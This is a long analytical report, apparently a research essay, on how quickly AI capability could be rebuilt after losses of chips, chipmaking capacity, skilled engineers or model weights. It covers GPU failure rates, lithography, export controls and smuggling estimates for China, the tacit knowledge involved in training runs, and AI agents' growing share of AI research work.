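Cooling made a clear difference on Titan. Cold air entered each cabinet from below, and Min, Wang and Chen (2026) estimated in *SSH-Net* that GPUs in the top cage were the most likely to fail and those in the bottom cage the least. Owners who could not buy replacements would probably run their chips cooler and more slowly, losing some computing power immediately but making the chips last longer.

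Switching most of the chips off could make the supply last much longer. Keeping 320,000 chips running at the high failure rate takes about 96,000 replacements a year. If 5 per cent of the stored chips also spoiled each year (only a guess), the rest of the 2025 stock could provide those replacements for about 48 years, compared with 14 years if every chip were running. To achieve this, somebody would have to control most of the world's chips and leave nearly all of them unused for decades. A company is unlikely to do that, but a government might do it on a smaller scale.

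Failures also make large training runs difficult before the chips run out. Meta's run stopped about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 320,000 chips would stop every nine or ten minutes, and more often as the chips aged. Engineers would have to save checkpoints frequently or design the software to continue without the failed chips. On Titan, some users coped with the failures by running smaller jobs or reserving a spare machine or two. Among jobs that used more than half the supercomputer, the share that used GPUs fell from about 59 per cent in 2015 to 42 per cent in 2016. It rose to 78 per cent in 2017, after the wave of failures had ended.

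The table's figures for the world assume that one developer could collect all the surviving chips for a single run. Part of this is plausible because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies that large can employ repair staff and move parts between sites, which a university with a few dozen chips cannot easily do.

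Other developers would run short much sooner. About 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there. If Chinese developers had a tenth of the 2025 stock and couldn't buy or make more, they would still be able to carry out the 10²⁷ FLOP run for about 6 years at the high failure rate, or 20 at the low one.

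## Could the ability to make advanced chips be withheld or lost?

The slow loss of existing chips would limit AI for long only if the ability to make new ones also stayed scarce. That ability depends on very complicated machines, specialised suppliers and the experience of tens of thousands of people. A few companies control the hardest parts, so chipmaking is easier to withhold than ideas, code or published weights.

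### From design file to finished chip

Nvidia designs AI chips but has no factories. Its engineers describe a circuit in code, and design software works out where to put the tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. TSMC then builds the circuit on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in factories called fabs.

The fab prints the circuit with light, a step known as lithography. A machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The narrowest line w it can print in a single exposure is roughly

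w = kλ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor that good engineering can reduce to about 0.3. Older "immersion" machines send deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. The newest ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength:

DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

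A fab can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by splitting one layer among several exposures. This technique, called multipatterning, takes longer and allows more mistakes. Process names such as "7 nm" label generations of chipmaking technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.

ASML's machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss guide the light through a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, each machine costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and the technology took nearly two decades to perfect.

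After each exposure, other machines etch away material or add more. A leading chip goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. In the last stage, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a piece of silicon full of fine wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large pieces of processor silicon, called dies, to eight stacks of memory.

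| Narrow point | Main firms | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | About 74% together (2024) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% of sales |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML | 98.7% |
| Making chips for other companies | TSMC | About 70% (2025) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21% and 17% (mid-2025) |

The figure for immersion machines comes from *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a news report on Chinese lithography. The research firm TrendForce estimated the shares for design software and TSMC, and Counterpoint estimated those for HBM.

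### Why drawings are not enough

The hardest part of chipmaking is getting a good yield, which is the proportion of dies that work. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 steps and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing no damage. The yield is then

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, the yield rises to about 90 per cent. A newcomer with the right drawings but slightly worse control over each step could therefore waste most of its wafers.

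Large dies are harder to make because each has more room for a defect. A simple formula for yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the die's area and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI suggests that this is why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, went from dies of about 665 square millimetres to dies of about 400. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre (an assumed figure), that change would raise the yield from 14 to 30 per cent.

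Engineers improve yield by examining failed chips, tracing each fault to a machine or material, and adjusting the process. They record the results in recipes, which list the temperature, gas flow and timing of every step. But a recipe that works on one machine may need changes on another. Intel's engineers could not be sure which differences mattered, so the company adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab reproduced the original down to details of its plumbing. As with Fogbank, the written process may leave out something important that nobody has noticed.

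The knowledge is also spread across many companies. ASML could publish every drawing it owns without revealing how Zeiss polishes the mirrors or how the German firm Trumpf builds the laser. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings for EUV.

Experienced people can still take much of this knowledge to a rival. Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC, went to Samsung and then, in 2017, to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC began producing 14 nm chips two years later. SMIC already had fabs, machines and trained staff, so this case shows how quickly an expert can improve an existing chipmaker, which is much easier than building one from nothing.

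### How TSMC moved its knowledge to Arizona

TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would build a fab in Phoenix and start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install its equipment. It planned to bring about 500 more workers from Taiwan, and reached an agreement with local unions that had objected. TSMC had also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to train in Taiwan, often for a year or more. In August 2024 The New York Times reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan.

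TSMC's Phoenix fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said that the fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. That was the company's own statement about early production, but by July 2026 the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

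The second fab is also taking a long time. TSMC finished the building in 2025, planned to start moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and expects to make 3 nm chips in volume in the second half of 2027. GeekRadar explains that TSMC must install the machines and get consistent results from them, and then customers must test their designs on the line. TSMC has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind. Part of that gap is deliberate, because Taiwan wants to keep the newest processes at home.

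Intel never stopped making chips in Arizona, so *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) slightly overstates the loss when it describes the project as restoring expertise that the United States lost long ago. The gap in packaging was more serious. When TSMC started making Blackwell wafers in Phoenix in October 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, and it began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

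TSMC's experience in Arizona shows that people on another continent can learn its skills well enough to match its original fabs. But they needed a lot of help. TSMC wanted the transfer to succeed, sent its own staff, and had working fabs where newcomers could practise. Even so, the first Arizona fab took four and a half years from announcement to volume production.

### Export controls on China

China has had to manage without that kind of help. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, and under American pressure the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering an EUV machine to SMIC. In 2020 new American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC's fabs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to HBM in December 2024.

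American policy has been less consistent on finished chips than on EUV machines. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision in July and later approved sales of the stronger H200. China, meanwhile, restricted imports of the H20. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the third quarter of 2026 but was no longer shipping them.

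Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an American rule from November meant to stop this. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks diversion is especially likely.

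*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, making up about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The largest reported case concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

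Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

### What Chinese firms can make

Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which will be about 23 million H100-equivalents. Feith, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent, though it compares Huawei with the whole United States.

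SMIC makes most of Huawei's new processors with DUV machines and multipatterning. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. But processors are not the main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could produce millions of Ascend dies a month with less than half of its advanced capacity.

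Memory is scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will have Chinese HBM. Half of Huawei's chips this year will have slower memory, which makes them less suitable for training. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

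Huawei's software is also a problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In 2026 Reuters reported that Ascend chips had been used for some of the training of DeepSeek's V4. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" includes several stages, and that Huawei did not say which ones used its chips.

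These comparisons with Nvidia can be misleading if a restraint has to last, because a country can fall ever further behind Nvidia and still have enough chips to train a powerful model. The 10²⁷ FLOP training run used earlier as an example needs about 320,000 H100s for 90 days. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to nearly three times that many, although slow memory and poor software would reduce what the chips could do. The chips with Chinese HBM come to only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei would need almost three years at that rate to supply one such run.

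### China's lithography machines

China's access to better chips depends mostly on lithography. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers on the team reverse-engineered parts of ASML's machines. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* adds that the builders could get parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market.

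The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found no change by August. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Asia Times.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts, and a weak source prints wafers too slowly to be economical. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

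China has made more progress on DUV machines. In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began mass-producing immersion machines, with the first ones due at Chinese chipmakers this year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because James estimates that China produces about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China's machines are also not fully independent of foreign suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reported that the most advanced machine Huawei is backing uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

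### Did the controls gain time or speed up substitution?

They probably did both. The evidence that they gained time is the shortage of Chinese-made chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers also still buy smuggled Nvidia chips, often well above the normal price, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's were as good.

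People who hold the opposite view point out that the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they could not otherwise have won. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but may accept Chinese ones, at extra cost, when Western chips are hard to get. Huawei now funds Chinese lithography firms and pushes SMIC to use their machines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

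Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. Its government had been spending heavily on self-sufficiency since at least 2014, so China would have replaced some foreign technology with its own anyway. The controls on EUV machines seem to have been the most successful, since seven years after the Dutch decision no Chinese fab has a working one. The controls on finished chips have let much more through. Neither has kept Chinese models far behind, as the short lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows, although smuggling, rented chips and distillation may all have helped those models keep up.

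The time gained is less impressive for a restraint lasting decades. A determined state with thousands of engineers might need 10 to 20 years to replace what ASML withheld from it, judging by the official target and the experts' doubts. It might need longer without foreign parts or former ASML staff.

### If the leading fabs closed for ten or twenty years

Suppose every country closed its most advanced fabs but went on making 28 nm and older chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Much of the knowledge would stay in use:

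| Skill | Would older production keep it alive? |
|---|---|
| Circuit design and design software | Mostly, though engineers would lose practice with the largest chips |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Yes |
| Etching, coating and cleaning wafers | Mostly, but not the tightest tolerances |
| Making ordinary memory | Yes |
| Stacking HBM and advanced packaging | Partly, because some camera sensors also use stacked chips |
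| EUV light sources, mirrors, masks and coatings | No |
| Getting a good yield at 5 nm and below | No |

Some of the engineers would remain too. If their ages were spread evenly from 25 to 65, a quarter would have retired after ten years and half after twenty. The most senior would have retired first, and those left would be out of practice. Stored EUV machines would also need spare parts and specialists from suppliers that had moved on to other work.

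Japan is a partial test of whether a country can regain the ability to make advanced chips. Its chipmakers gave up developing leading-edge processors in the early 2010s, at around 40 nm. In 2022 the government backed a new company, Rapidus, to make 2 nm chips. Rapidus sent engineers to learn from IBM in New York, bought an EUV machine from ASML, and had working 2 nm transistors by July 2025, with mass production planned for 2027. Like the Polar Inuit with their kayaks, the Japanese could learn from people who had kept up the craft, but after a worldwide closure there would be no such people to learn from.

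But a chipmaker would not need EUV to make useful AI chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 using only DUV. SMIC went from 14 nm chips in 2019 to 7 nm ones by about 2021, also without EUV. Engineers who had kept 28 nm production going could probably repeat these steps in five to ten years, since they would have the machines and know that multipatterning works. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the 10²⁷ FLOP run would need about a million of them.

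Recovering EUV would take longer. The original development took nearly two decades, but part of that time was spent finding out whether the idea would work. A later team would have drawings, patents and perhaps some old machines. After a ten-year closure, with many veterans still available, it might succeed in five to ten years. After a twenty-year closure, recovery seems more likely to take ten to fifteen years. These are guesses, and they assume a government willing to spend tens of billions of dollars. Closing the older fabs as well would make recovery much slower, but hospitals, power grids and car factories depend on their chips.

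## What do skilled people know that is not written down?

Training a frontier model, like running a chip factory, takes experience as well as instructions. Engineers have to decide which experiments are worth the computing time, work out why a run is going wrong, keep thousands of chips working together, and judge which text will improve the model. Some of this skill exists only in people, so it could disappear when they retire. But engineers have written down a lot of what they know, and AI models can now do part of the work.

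### Meta's logbook

In late 2021 a team at Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model as large as GPT-3, and later published its engineers' daily logbook. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, says that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", and gives Meta's as an example.

The run used 992 A100 chips and took about two months. According to *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on the model, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times, and software probably restarted it another 70 times or more, or about one stop every 14 hours. At each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers to find the faulty ones, removed those and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 servers.

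The loss also shot up several times. The engineers found that the run could recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint, chosen because certain internal measurements still seemed healthy there, and lowered the learning rate. Early in the run they also tightened "gradient clipping", which scales down any correction to the weights that exceeds a size limit, by lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.3.

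The engineers chose the figure of 0.3 by trial rather than from theory, and the run became steadier after they tried it. A later team can take a list of remedies from the logbook, but it still has to work out which one suits its own model.

### Judgement in a modern run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is one of the fullest recent accounts of training a language model. It is based on training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. Tunstall, who co-wrote the guide, argued in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the important decisions are left out of the published paper.

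The SmolLM3 team threw away a training run after 1 trillion tokens and started again because of a bug in the code that split each layer of the model among several chips. Each chip should have started with different random numbers for its share of the weights, but the bug gave them all the same ones. The loss still fell normally, so a monitoring program like the K2 Team's, which watches for jumps in the loss, would not have caught the bug. The engineers became suspicious because the model was doing worse on tests than an older model about half its size had done at the same stage. They listed what had changed since the older model and tested the possible causes on small models until they found the bug.

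Choosing experiments also takes judgement. Engineers usually test a design choice with an ablation, a small training run that changes one thing. But even 20 yes-or-no choices give about a million combinations, too many to test, and two changes that each help alone may do harm together. Hugging Face advises starting with a design that already works and adding tested changes one at a time, but engineers still have to guess which few changes are worth testing.

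Plans can also change during a run. In 2022, an international group was training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, when DeepMind published its revised scaling law. The law implied that large models needed more text than most developers had been using. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the group then trained for an extra 25 billion tokens, which required repeating text.

Training data is hard to judge because text that people value may not be good training material. Although scientific papers are full of knowledge, Hugging Face warns that they can make small models worse because their content is specialised and their style is narrow. Engineers test their guesses about which data will help by training small models on different mixtures, and experienced engineers waste fewer runs because they guess better.

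### How much engineers have written down

Dozens of people worked for a year to build BLOOM's software and training text. Hugging Face, which started that project, now informally estimates that two or three people with enough chips could do the main training of a model like Llama 3. The estimate leaves out the later training stages. Better software and published designs probably explain most of the drop in staff needed.

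New teams usually build on earlier work. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on the design of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. A team that copies a proven design benefits from thousands of earlier experiments, even if it doesn't know why the designers made each choice. Published guides also help, such as Hugging Face's guide to dividing a training run among many chips. It draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

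Ordinary software now handles much of the recovery from hardware failures. *HLAT* (2024) describes models trained on Amazon's own AI chips. In a trial run without automatic recovery, the system was working only 77.83 per cent of the time. In the main training, a program automatically replaced faulty machines and restarted the run, which raised the figure to 98.81 per cent. Over 100 days, that would reduce the lost time from about 22 days to just over one.

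Teams that use such software still need to plan for failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an earlier K2 model with 65 billion weights, reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips. The team kept four spare servers so that it could swap one in and restart quickly. The Salamandra engineers had to submit a new job by hand after each error, unless they had queued one in advance.

The public guides also stop well short of the frontier. A fault that appears once a year on 512 chips would appear about every two days on 100,000 chips, and few people outside the largest companies have dealt with clusters of that size. These companies are also disclosing less, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

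### When experienced people move

Companies pay a great deal for people with this experience. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. But a company racing its competitors might pay that much just to save six months, so these offers aren't good evidence that the researchers' skill would take decades to replace.

Two laboratories that started in 2023 give a better idea of how long it takes to build the skill. Elon Musk announced xAI in July of that year. Most of his eleven co-founders had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. In February 2025, 19 months after the announcement, xAI's Grok 3 model took first place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

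DeepSeek also began in July 2023, as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, and released R1 after 18 months. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he hired mainly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

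So hiring veterans of the leading laboratories doesn't seem to be essential, just as several countries built an atomic bomb without anyone from an earlier design team. But DeepSeek had relevant experience before R1. The hedge fund behind it already had about 10,000 A100 chips and staff who used them, and DeepSeek had trained several smaller models. Hugging Face calls model training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and thinks a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. DeepSeek's rapid series of models fits that view. A team that could rarely do a large run would presumably learn more slowly.

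When people leave, their old employer seldom loses all they knew. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, the year after Anthropic's founders left. In early August 2026, after a wave of senior departures from Google DeepMind and delays to another model, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected Google to release Gemini 4 in June 2027. Google released it on 13 October 2026. But as FutureSearch noted, Google had announced the start of a major training run for the model in July. Many of the important decisions had probably been made by then, so the departures may still do damage later.

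### How much of the research can AI agents do?

AI agents now do some of the work that used to require an experienced engineer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much of their AI research companies have automated. Records of agents at work inside these companies are therefore more informative, though they come from the companies themselves.

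OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. It estimates how long each task would take a person, and how often its agents complete the task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March 2026 | Unaided success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
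| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise may not come from better agents. Results also varied widely by type of work: between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

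*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a bad idea count the same as eight hours spent solving a problem. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output, but the figure does not measure output.

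OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, since a short plan can direct a lot of work. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which suggests that people still did much of the steering.

In November, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If they are right, 60 people with agents do at least as much as 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much each. But in a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating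 their effect.

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although agents had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, because an agent can write most of the lines in a change while a person decides what the change should do. It is also compatible with OpenAI's higher success rates, because OpenAI counted tasks that its researchers had chosen to give to an agent, presumably ones they thought it could do.

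Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in late November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress. Agents may have improved between the two statements, or they may help people a lot without being able to work alone. The October report is better evidence of how much human skill Google still needed, because it describes an assessment rather than one executive's view.

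### Skill that can be copied

When an agent learns to diagnose a faulty run, the skill is stored in its weights. It is still tacit in the sense that nobody can read it there as a list of instructions. But it is very easy to copy and doesn't fade without practice. A new engineer may need years to become good at the job, but a laboratory can start a thousand copies of an agent as soon as it has chips to run them.

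The best open-weight models are only several months behind the closed ones, so people outside the leading companies already have a good part of this skill. An AI agent from 2026, though, may be poor at diagnosing faults in chips designed ten years later, and it won't know about a company's failed experiments unless someone gives it the records.

The skills most at risk of disappearing are therefore those that AI agents perform badly and that people have not written down. One is choosing a research direction when there is little evidence. Another is noticing that something is wrong when every automatic check looks normal, as the SmolLM3 engineers did. Physically repairing very large clusters also depends on technicians who have worked on them.

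### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

There seems to be no good study of whether AI researchers are losing their skills. OpenAI's September report has some indirect evidence. Attendance has fallen this year at the sessions several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. They may be getting good answers faster from agents, which OpenAI's staff say are excellent at this kind of troubleshooting. But newcomers also learned from experienced colleagues in those sessions, and someone who always asks an agent to fix a problem may never learn to fix it.

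An experiment supports that worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete a task with a software library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The programmers with AI did not finish the task significantly faster. The experiment measured learning on one short task and did not test whether experts forget what they already know.

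Experts may lose some of their skill after they start using AI. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which these doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

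Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than engineers have relied on AI agents. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still control the plane by hand and read its instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments. If AI research is similar, engineers who rely on agents will probably still be able to write code but get worse at diagnosing faults.

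This would matter most if a restraint also took away the AI agents. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and laboratories could make engineers practise on small models without AI help. With a program like Karpathy's *nanochat*, a practice run costs less than $100. But some of the worst faults appear only when thousands of chips run together, and practising at that scale would cost far more.

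## If one layer were lost, could the others rebuild it?

A laboratory that lost its best engineers could train new ones if it still had chips for them to practise on and records for them to study. Most layers can be rebuilt from the others, but the cost and delay vary greatly. Each row of the table covers a case in which one layer has vanished, the other five survive, and a rich government or company wants to rebuild the missing one. All the costs and times are rough estimates.

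| Lost layer | What could rebuild it | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Skilled people and existing code, plus new experiments for secret methods | Little for published ideas, up to billions of dollars for secret ones | Weeks for published ideas, months to years for secret ones |
| Code | Ideas, skilled people and AI agents | $1 million to $10 million | Weeks with agents, a year or more without |
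| Weights | All five other layers together | $1.4 billion for one frontier model | 2 to 4 months |
| Data | The public web, libraries, paid experts and text-generating models | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Months for web text, years for records of users |
| Chips and leading fabs | Older fabs, engineers and the written record | $50 billion to $100 billion | 6 to 12 years |
| Skilled people | The written record, and chips to practise on | $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion | 2 to 5 years |

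### Retraining the closed models

Suppose every developer of closed models deleted its weights, including the backups, but kept its chips, code, data and staff. The public models would survive, so the best remaining model would be only several months behind the deleted ones.

Retraining an old model is very cheap. Matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and just over $70 with *nanochat* by January 2026. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that this was a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. In March a contributor switched to a different training dataset, which cut the run from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and Karpathy lowered the price to $48.

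Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes the lower cost of beating GPT-2 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Somebody who had to use 2019 chips would therefore get only part of the saving. A company replacing a model it trained last month would save almost nothing, because these improvements build up over years.

DeepSeek-V3 is a better guide to the cost of a large run. It has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt these numbers. It also reports that training a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better took 30.84 million chip-hours.

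The $5.576 million covers only the rent for the chips. It leaves out salaries, DeepSeek's earlier research and its test runs on designs, methods and data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, V3 needed between $25 million and $58 million of computing in all.

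V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model. A company that had lost all its models might therefore have to retrain a teacher model first, or use a public one.

For a current frontier model, take the same 10²⁷ FLOP run as before, although the newest models may have needed more. On H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed, the run takes

10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 690 million chip-hours

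or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them could finish the run in about five weeks. The later stages of training might add one to three months, which is a guess.

If the company also had to repeat its research, and research cost as much relative to final training as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the total would rise to about $15 billion. But its code and staff would still hold most of what it had learned, so the cost would probably be much closer to $1.4 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1.4 billion is less than two weeks' spending.

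### Starting again from older factories

Losing the chips would be far worse. Suppose every chip and factory more advanced than 28 nm were gone, but the older factories, the engineers and everything written remained. Engineers would probably need five to ten years to relearn how to make something like Nvidia's A100. They would then need about a million of them to complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run in 90 days.

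An A100's die covers 8.26 square centimetres, and about 60 fit on a wafer. With 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives

60 × e^(−8.26 × 0.3) ≈ 5 working dies per wafer

so a million chips would take 200,000 wafers. A fab that processed 10,000 wafers a month would need 20 months. If it had a third as many defects, it would get about 26 working dies per wafer and need only four months. The defect rates and the fab's output are assumptions, and designers can rescue some dies by switching off the faulty parts. Either way, making the chips would take much less time than relearning how to make them.

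A million A100s, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, a new data centre of that size costs about $38 billion up front. Some of the old buildings and power lines could be reused, but the new fabs would cost tens of billions of dollars more.

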